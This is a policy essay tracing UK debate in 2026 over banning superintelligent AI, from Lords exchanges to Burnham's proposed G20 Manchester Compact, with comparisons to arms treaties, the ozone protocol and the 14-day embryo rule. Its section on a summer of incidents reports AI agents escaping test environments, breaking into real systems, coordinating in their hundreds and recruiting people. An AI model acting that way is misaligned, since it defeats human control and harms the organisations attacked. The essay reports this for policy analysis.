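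Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda kept developing superintelligence. He said nuclear weapons had spread even though they need huge installations that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything.

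This is a good argument against a ban in Britain alone, but Lord Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham also assumed that the country that built a superintelligence first would be able to use it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, that country gains nothing by building it first. Al-Qaeda is an unlikely competitor while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, although Markham's fear becomes more realistic as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. His own proposal was for Britain to invest heavily in checking models and in finding out whether a kill switch was possible, and to offer any workable switch to the whole world.

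### The government's reply

Baroness Lloyd did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She repeated that regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, and said she could not "speculate on any further legislation". Close collaboration with the companies had let AISI test more than 30 models, and she thought this was "the best way to proceed". AISI also supported a £15 million research programme on keeping AI under control, and coordinated a network of government testing bodies whose members included the United States and the European Union.

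She ended with the economy, telling peers that Britain aimed to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI and that this "is the way that will keep us safest of all". On this view, a country that falls behind has no say in how others build the technology, so slowing down is itself dangerous. The claim is reasonable for ordinary AI, but for superintelligence it assumes that the leader can control what it builds, which Lord Hunt and his supporters disputed.

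On 3 February Baroness Berger, who backs ControlAI's campaign, asked when superintelligence would arrive and what it would do to Britain. Parallel Parliament (2026) records the reply of Lord Leong, a government whip, who said some experts believed that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected in the next couple of years, which overstated his answer. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said most experts forecast it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

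Berger asked when regulation would come, and Leong replied that the government would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation. That left ministers free to do nothing, since they would decide what was necessary. Leong also told the House that AISI tested frontier models against "clear red lines", including deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Although crossing a red line normally has consequences, AISI had no power to stop a company whose model failed, and Leong announced no such power.

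When Lord Hunt published his article two weeks later, the government's position was therefore that superintelligence might not be possible, that AISI was watching for it, and that existing regulators were enough for nearly everything else.

### A new prime minister and a summer of incidents

By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and responsibility for AI had moved closer to the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior technology minister, had become minister for AI with a right to attend Cabinet, and worked partly from the Cabinet Office.

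He took over after a series of accidents. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to him on 4 September about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. She asked whether developers had to report such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Onwurah was also concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, which she saw as a clear conflict of interest. The government relied on AI companies' cooperation, and someone who had recently advised it on AI was now paid to represent one of them.

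Narayan (2026) made a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, three days later, the day before Alex Sobel introduced the ASI Bill. He described agents that had escaped an isolated test environment, entered real systems, coordinated in their hundreds and tried to get people to act for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases. AISI's involvement was awkward because ministers had spent the year presenting its work as their main safeguard. Narayan said AISI had stopped the activity, published an investigation and begun to tighten its own security.

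He told MPs that all of the incidents had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. He also warned that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them.

The first of these points is reassuring about the technology, but it undermines the policy Baroness Lloyd had set out, under which regulators would deal with AI at the point of use. These accidents happened before anyone was using the models, so no hospital or bank regulator could have prevented them. Lord Clement-Jones had made this objection about superintelligence in January, and by September it applied to existing systems.

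Narayan mainly offered measures to protect the potential victims of an attack. He listed £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, £210 million for the cyber defences of public services, a further £90 million for the wider economy, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Yet he also told Parliament that every organisation the agents had attacked already met its country's security standards. If good defences did not stop the agents, the obvious next step is to require developers to contain them. Narayan promised only to consider whether guidance and a code of practice should cover autonomous systems more fully.

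### The September letter

The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham on 11 September wanted an international agreement as well as Sobel's bill. Stan reports that they urged him to form "a coalition of the willing" against what they saw as a threat to national and international security. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included Baroness Foster, who had asked for much the same in January. Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created".

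The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Ministers were exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a very short digest of the Guardian's report. This position was a slight advance on "legislate where necessary".

Three days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published a broader case for legislation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress when an AI system causes harm. The committee called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties in proportion to the risk. Sobel was therefore pressing the government for a ban on the most extreme systems and, as the committee's chair, for ordinary regulation of the rest. The call for regulation had the support of the committee, whose members come from several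 parties and both Houses.

The idea of a halt also reached the Liberal Democrat leadership. On 21 September, Alencar (2026) reported in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* that the party's leader would call for a pause in a speech to members the next day. Davey would also suggest that Britain could host a global agency to prevent "reckless" development of AI. Two of the four peers who favoured a halt in January were Liberal Democrats, so the position was not new to the party, but a party leader can put it to the prime minister in the Commons and to voters at an election.

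Burnham took up the other half of the letter. On 22 September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported that he would use the 2027 presidency to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. The next day, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported Burnham's view that governments, rather than technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. This was only eleven days after the letter. The signatories may have influenced him, but officials would have been planning for the presidency anyway, and the summer's incidents gave him reason enough to seek an agreement.

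The rest of the government lagged behind the prime minister. Lord Goldsmith asked what ministers were discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office on 28 September, said that regulators dealt with most AI systems "at the point of use" and listed AISI's international partnerships. He did not mention superintelligence or the agreement that the prime minister had promised six days before. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

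### MPs in the autumn

The Commons had paid the subject less attention than the Lords. Iqbal Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, had secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025, but it took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the topic they discuss (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli in west Wales, spoke in that debate and also tried to bring the subject into the main chamber. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced that he would use a debate on the evening of 26 October to ask the government to restrict the development of superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement. But *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described another debate, planned for 19 November,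 as the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI. The October debate may therefore have been postponed, or may have had a narrower subject.

Lake's demands for November were binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. He pointed to agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. The new phrase "runaway machine intelligence" fits the events of the autumn better than "superintelligence" because it describes a process that has escaped its makers' control, however capable it is. For the same reason, it comes closer to describing the danger from AI that builds AI.

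Meanwhile the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had begun a long inquiry. On 13 October its members heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. Announcing the inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

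The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It praised AISI but noted that it is not a regulator. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, nothing guarantees that AISI will see a model before its release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee, which had a Labour chair and a Labour majority, had identified the weakness in the answers that Baroness Lloyd and Lord Leong gave at the start of the year.

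The committee identified ten gaps, several of which correspond to measures the more sceptical peers had asked for in January. Lord Tarassenko had asked for a legal right of access to models, and the committee found that this was missing. Baroness Neville-Jones had asked for a duty to report, which is close to the mandatory incident reporting that the committee also found lacking. Other gaps concern independent verification of companies' safety claims, safeguards for irreversible releases, and protection for whistleblowers.

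Two of the gaps, the lack of controls on training and the lack of a power to stop dangerous models, are relevant to a halt. A government with both powers could prevent a company from building or releasing a particular dangerous model. A moratorium would instead ban everyone from building such models, so the government would not have to show that each one is dangerous.

The committee's reasons also differ from Lord Hunt's. It argued that Britain will gain from AI only if people trust the technology. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This makes safety a condition of growth, which is an easier argument to put to the Treasury than one about extinction. But it gives ministers no reason to give up that growth if stopping development turns out to be the only safe course.

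The committee proposed five complementary approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. The convention matters because British law cannot reach most of the leading developers. The committee invited evidence on how Britain could secure one through the G20 in 2027.

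The government next replied formally on 20 November, to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Ministers again emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Their position on domestic law had hardly changed since January.

### The Manchester Compact

Ten days later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham changed the government's tone when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Byrne, who published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), asked him how he would respond to AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham asked the MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read from the letter that AISI's directors had sent him the day before.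 He said the prospect of AI that improves itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months".

He attributed what he called a change in posture to AISI's advice and to conversations with other leaders and with the companies, where some people had told him that "intervention is needed". He had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the two executives whose words Lord Hunt had relied on in February. AI-assisted cyberattacks were a more immediate threat. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, and one recent victim was the Department for Work and Pensions.

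Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 countries to agree in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out the same day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
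- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from "bad actors".

The second and third guardrails are the most practical. Developers already know how to report incidents and admit inspectors, so a government could turn both into law quickly. Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne warned that this could fail, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Even with full access, experts would help the companies more than the public if they could publish little of what they found.

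The fourth guardrail is an aim rather than a rule. It could affect companies that publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot then keep those models from bad actors, but Burnham did not mention any consequences for such companies.

The first could be as strict as a moratorium or mean almost nothing. AISI's directors had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the Compact required this before developers could build more powerful systems, they would have to stop until somebody solved the problem, which is how Stuart Russell interpreted the Statement on Superintelligence. Developers could sign and carry on if the Compact only made it a goal. The statement does not make clear what would happen to a developer that could not show its models were under control. AISI was due to publish proposals for international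 standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may show more clearly how strict ministers intend it to be.

### How close Burnham came to Lord Hunt

Burnham's position in November was much closer to Lord Hunt's article than Baroness Lloyd's had been in January, but Burnham and Lord Hunt still differ on the main point.

| | Lord Hunt's article, February | Burnham's statement, November |
|---|---|---|
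| The danger | Experts warn of irreversible loss of control | The world is nearing "a dangerous tipping point" |
| Who must act | Governments, because companies cannot stop by themselves | Elected governments, with the companies' cooperation |
| Britain's part | "Uniquely positioned" to lead | To convene the G20 and share AISI's expertise |
| International aim | A moratorium on superintelligence | A compact based on four guardrails |
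| What must stop | Development of superintelligence | No activity named |
| When work may go on | When scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | While people remain in control |
| British law | Targeted rules for the most powerful models | A cyber security law now, and perhaps an AI law later |

Lord Hunt's article quoted other people's warnings about what might happen one day. Burnham, the prime minister, went further on the danger by describing recursive self-improvement as a process already under way. In January, a minister under his predecessor had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable at all.

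According to Davies, Burnham had already called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation, the same words that Lord Hunt used. But Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and no approach that everyone else must adopt, and he presented its role as bringing countries together. Lord Hunt, by contrast, wants Britain to make a specific proposal and persuade other countries to accept it.

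The largest difference is that Lord Hunt would halt development until certain conditions are met, while Burnham would let it continue provided that certain conditions are met. Burnham's approach shifts the burden of proof away from the developer. Under a moratorium, development stays halted while it is uncertain whether a system is safe. Under the guardrails as Burnham described them, a company can keep building despite that uncertainty unless an inspector or a government finds a problem and has the power to act. AISI's directors stressed how uncertain they were, so this difference could decide whether any development stops in practice.

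Burnham might answer that a halt was never an option. Countries that would refuse a moratorium may accept reporting and inspection, and the inspectors could later help enforce something stricter. He also told the committee that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language". That is a sensible response to Baroness Neville-Jones's worry about Washington, but countries may agree on the mildest guardrails and treat the matter as settled.

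### Waiting for the G20

Business Quarter reported on 2 December that Burnham, when asked whether there would be an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national law. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, but gave no timetable for anything else. Putting international principles first placed him closer to Lord Hunt, whose article does not propose a British ban as a first step, than to Sobel, who wants Britain to legislate and then persuade others.

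The order matters because international agreement takes time. Burnham hopes to secure it at the G20 summit in November 2027. At the pace AISI has measured on cyber tasks, the systems in use by then will manage tasks about five times as long as systems could when Burnham spoke, and Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were exceeding that pace. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to begin applying safeguards before the summit. The measures that the two committees recommended would let Britain do so without waiting for other countries, and most of them, such as compulsory incident reporting, would weaken its negotiating position only slightly.

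By 4 December the plan was already in difficulty. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. It calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in the September letter to Burnham.

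## What earlier treaties and the IVF rules show

Andy Burnham hopes to get an agreement on AI through the G20 by November 2027. Lord Hunt wants a much stricter one, and he thinks it is possible because governments have managed difficult agreements before. His examples come from arms control and Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In the January debate, Lord Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

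These treaties differ widely in how long they took, how members check on one another and which countries stayed out. Times in the table are counted from the first serious proposal, which sometimes came from campaigners rather than a government.

| Agreement | First proposal to entry into force | How members check compliance | Who is outside or has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1979 to 1988 | Inspections, exchanges of data, satellites | Covered only the two superpowers; ended in 2019 |
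| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1976 to 1997 | Declarations and inspections | Israel, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 to 1970 | Inspections of nuclear material | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Ottawa Treaty | 1992 to 1999 | Members' own annual reports | United States, Russia, China, India and others; five European members have left |
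| Arms Trade Treaty | 1997 to 2014 | Members' own annual reports | United States, Russia, India and others |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 to 1989 | National data and measurements of the air | Nobody |

### A missile treaty between two countries

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had scrapped 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases and let inspectors check it. Menzel, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, notes that the treaty also allowed continuous monitoring around one missile factory in each country for thirteen years.

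Lord Hunt is right that the superpowers reached this agreement after a period of terrible relations, but they did not get there by showing restraint first. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate and, in the same decision, agreed to station new American missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when the missiles began to arrive, and returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Historians still argue over whether the deployment or Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending did more to produce the treaty. Each side gave up weapons it already had in return for the other doing the same, and both kept missiles on aircraft and submarines that could reach many of the same targets.

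Britain was not a party to the INF Treaty. It hosted 119 of the 309 American cruise missiles deployed in Europe, more than any other country, and signed a separate agreement so that Soviet inspectors could visit its bases. Lord Hunt's article does not claim that Britain had a role in the treaty. In his January speech, he mistakenly said that over 98 per cent of nations had ratified both the INF Treaty and the chemical weapons treaty. The INF Treaty had two parties, and his article applies the figure only to chemical weapons.

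The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, the same month as Lord Hunt's article. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mentions this expiry but still considers nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI. It may be, but agreements that follow it would probably need renewing.

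### Chemical weapons and the 98 per cent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is Lord Hunt's best example. It bans a whole category of weapon, including its development and production, and applies the same rule to every member. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, lists 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members therefore make up 193 of 197 states, or 98 per cent, so Lord Hunt's figure is correct. NACWC's *Status of Participation*, a page from India's authority for the convention, gives the same percentage for the members' share of the world's population and chemical industry.

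Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

McBain (2013) pointed out in *Syria* that Russia and the United States had still not met their obligations sixteen years after the convention came into force. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and Britain holds Russia responsible. Even so, countries have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents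 under international supervision, which supports Lord Hunt's claim that the convention made the world safer.

Lord Hunt can fairly call Britain's role central. Britain proposed a draft convention in 1976, and in the 1980s it worked out much of the compromise on challenge inspections and practised them at its own military sites. But a German diplomat chaired the last year of negotiations, and agreement depended on the United States and the Soviet Union deciding to give up their stocks.

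Baroness Foster told the Lords that Geoffrey Hinton had also pointed to the international ban on chemical weapons as a template. The first such ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, outlawed the use of gas but let countries keep it. A ban on possession came into force 72 years later.

Britain also proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, which Lord Hunt doesn't mention. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, when the programme had been violating the treaty for well over a decade. A moratorium on superintelligence could not survive a secret violation on that scale.

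### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons. It let the five countries that had tested one before 1967 keep theirs, on condition that they did not pass them on and that they negotiated in good faith towards disarmament. The other countries that joined gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear power, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

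President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit, though it has had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

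Britain played a smaller part in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than the word "central" suggests. Ireland made the original proposal, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the text. Britain helped persuade its allies to support the treaty, was the first nuclear-armed state to ratify it, and is one of three governments that hold its official copies.

The superpowers had tried something much more ambitious twenty years earlier. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan is closer to a moratorium on superintelligence than anything on Lord Hunt's list, but it failed. According to Hatz's review of 43 studies, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union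 saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

Lord Hunt's proposal faces the same difficulty. A halt to frontier development would keep Chinese companies some months behind American ones, and China might well see it as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries will sometimes accept a permanent disadvantage if they get something in return. However, most of the countries that did so were not close to building a bomb, while China is close to the front in AI.

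### Landmines and the arms trade

The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Campaigners launched their appeal in 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban within fourteen months, and 122 of them signed in December 1997. Canada had gone outside the usual disarmament talks because any one country could block a decision there.

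Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium and South Africa did much more than Britain to bring about the mine ban. Britain's Conservative government preferred to restrict mines rather than ban them, and Labour changed the policy after winning the election of May 1997. By then the campaign was well advanced, and Diana, Princess of Wales, was its most famous supporter. Britain then ratified the treaty quickly, in July 1998.

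Canada got the landmine treaty agreed quickly by leaving out the countries that would have objected. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban still saved many lives, because a field without mines is safer whatever other armies do. But it depends on members feeling secure, and several stopped feeling secure after Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect in February 2026, the same month Lord Hunt cited the treaty as an example.

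The record supports Lord Hunt's example of the Arms Trade Treaty. Britain was one of seven governments that introduced the first United Nations resolution on it, in 2006, and it kept pressing for the treaty until the General Assembly adopted the text in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked agreement by consensus, so supporters took the text to a vote and won by 154 to 3. The G20 also works by consensus, but it has no option of holding a vote when a member objects.

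The treaty is much weaker than a ban. It forbids governments from approving arms exports that they know would be used for genocide or certain other crimes, but leaves each government to assess the risk of lesser abuses itself. Campaigners accused Britain of breaking the treaty by licensing weapons that Saudi Arabia used in Yemen, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled, under Britain's own export rules, that ministers had not properly assessed the risk. Similar arguments would follow if each government decided whether its own AI developers were close to superintelligence.

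### The ozone layer

Lord Clement-Jones wrongly told the Lords that every country signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, during the Cold War. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day, in September 1987, and ratification became universal only in 2009. He was right that the talks were quick, at about nine months, and both superpowers joined the protocol early.

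The protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1990, members agreed to phase them out completely. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India, which had held back, then joined. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so staying out was costly.

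Scientists can detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising when they should have been falling. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. AI has no equivalent check, because training a model leaves no trace in the air that foreign scientists could measure.

British scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, but the British government at first resisted strong controls, partly to protect the chemical company ICI, and the United States led instead. Margaret Thatcher then changed course, and London hosted the 1990 meeting that agreed the phase-out, so it seems a country can still help a treaty after initially resisting strong controls.

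In one respect, the Montreal Protocol is a better model for Lord Hunt than the arms treaties, because governments quickly agreed on a limited measure and made it stricter as the evidence grew. This is also the strongest argument for Burnham's Manchester Compact, although Burnham doesn't have a number or a date to start from, as the ozone negotiators did.

### The 14-day rule

Lord Hunt's article wrongly gives IVF as a case of Britain regulating a technology before it had fully arrived. The first IVF baby was born in Oldham in 1978, and Parliament did not regulate IVF until the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the government's inquiry, later recalled that ministers had wanted advice on whether to permit IVF at all.

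In the Lords he made a better argument, about embryo research, which he credited to Baroness Harding. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. Nobody could do that at the time, and according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017), scientists could manage only about seven days until 2016, when two teams reached twelve or thirteen. Lord Hunt said that embryos could be kept alive for only two days in Warnock's time, which is probably too low, since researchers had grown them for at least five days by 1971. His point still holds, because the rule was proposed some three decades before the technology came close to the limit.

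The committee's method is useful to anyone trying to define superintelligence. Its members accepted that embryos develop continuously and that there is no single biological stage at which research must stop. They still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested seventeen days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association suggested fourteen. The committee chose fourteen because a structure called the primitive streak appears on about the fifteenth day, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all research on embryos and dissented.

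A limit can therefore work without marking a natural boundary, as long as everyone can tell whether they are within it. A cap on the computation used in training would also be clear, but officials would have to keep lowering it. The embryo limit doesn't need this adjustment because the pace of embryo development doesn't change.

A British ethical limit on AI could spread to other countries without a treaty, as the 14-day rule for embryo research did. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979 (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018, *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*), but Britain put it into law and made it famous. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds a version of it in almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research. One of the two teams that came close to the limit in 2016 was American and had no legal duty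 to stop, but it ended its experiments by day fourteen out of respect for the rule, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

This is real evidence for Lord Hunt, but the incentives to break the rule were unusually weak. A country that let its scientists keep embryos for twenty days might learn more about miscarriage, but it would gain no power over its neighbours, and they would have no need to follow. AI companies and governments believe that leading their race would bring power over rivals, who would therefore have to keep up. For most of the rule's history, scientists also could not have broken it even if they had wanted to. Once they could, pressure to relax it grew. Appleby and Bredenoord argued for 28 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the research, has recommended that Parliament extend the limit. Parallel Parliament's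 *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025) records that ministers had no plans to do so when a peer asked in July 2025.

Lord Hunt also told the Lords that Warnock's framework became "a national competitive advantage" for British research, and that leadership on superintelligence could bring the same benefit. British scientists gained because the law clearly set out what they could do and licensed it. A moratorium might similarly help developers of specialised AI if it left their work plainly legal, which ControlAI's draft bill does not. The idea of copying Warnock predates this campaign. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee recommended it for AI eight years before the debate, and governments did not take it up.

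In 1995, governments also agreed a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. This is an encouraging precedent for a ban in advance, but blinding lasers had limited military value and nobody expected them to decide a war.

### Two years of talks

Negotiators working on missiles or mines could assume that the object under discussion would be much the same when they finished. Those working on AI can't. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every five months, roughly the pace AISI has found for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. After t months it has grown by a factor of

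2^(t/5)

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every five months, it would grow about 28-fold (2^4.8) during a two-year negotiation. Models that could handle a one-hour task at the start would handle a 28-hour task by the end. The growth would be about 3.5-fold over the nine months of the Montreal talks, and about 7-fold over the fourteen months between Axworthy's invitation and the signing in Ottawa.

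These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Extending the same calculation over the 248 months that the Chemical Weapons Convention took would give models that could complete tasks several times as long as the age of the universe. The trend could slow or speed up, and a model that can do a task 28 times as long is not 28 times as intelligent or dangerous. The calculation supports only the conclusion that a treaty written for the models that exist on its opening day could be badly out of date before anyone ratified it.

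Some earlier treaties let members update their terms as circumstances change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without every parliament having to ratify the change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add substances to its lists, as they did with the Novichok agents after the Salisbury poisonings. An AI treaty could likewise put its technical limits in an annex that members revise every few months.

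Governments can also stop first and negotiate afterwards. The closest precedent, which Lord Hunt does not mention, began in November 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. They did so without a binding treaty or inspections. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a long series of explosions that it had evidently prepared in advance.

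The talks continued after the pause ended. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, pressed President Kennedy to keep trying, and in 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow three. The episode supports Lord Hunt in that rivals halted a weapons programme by mutual consent, and Britain was a party to the agreement. But it also shows how one side can use a pause to prepare, and Britain was included in the talks because it had bombs of its own to stop testing.

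### What made agreement possible

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents a draft treaty, says that governments have done similar things "to some extent", but warns against concluding that they know how to stop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their treaty differs in an important way from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would prevent a threat from arising rather than contain one that already exists.

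The treaties that worked best dealt with things that inspectors could find and count. AI partly fits this description because it needs chips, and Hatz reports that several scholars want to control these as governments control uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whom she covers, favour this approach but note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a finished model can leak as a computer file, which has no nuclear equivalent. Baker, who studied how nuclear treaties are verified, is more hopeful. He thinks verification for AI could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

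Inspectors cannot rely on counting if permitted and forbidden things look alike. Hickey, whose work covers the INF Treaty, argues that they need to be able to tell the two apart. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres is hard to mistake for a short-range one, but a data centre used to train a forbidden model may look exactly the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

Governments have also found it easier to give up things they could replace. Armies that renounced gas still had explosives, and the superpowers that scrapped some missiles kept others. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Specialised systems and existing models can partly provide many of the benefits that people expect from superintelligence, which is the most useful thing Lord Hunt could tell the Treasury. But a government that wants a decisive military advantage, or a company that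 hopes to automate most of the economy, has no obvious substitute.

Above all, the great powers wanted the agreements that restrained them. Where they did not, as with the landmine ban led by Canada, smaller countries could still do some good on their own. The September letter to Burnham proposed a similar "coalition of the willing", but that would not work here because a moratorium without the United States and China would miss nearly all the work it was meant to stop. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like and see restraint as in their own interest.

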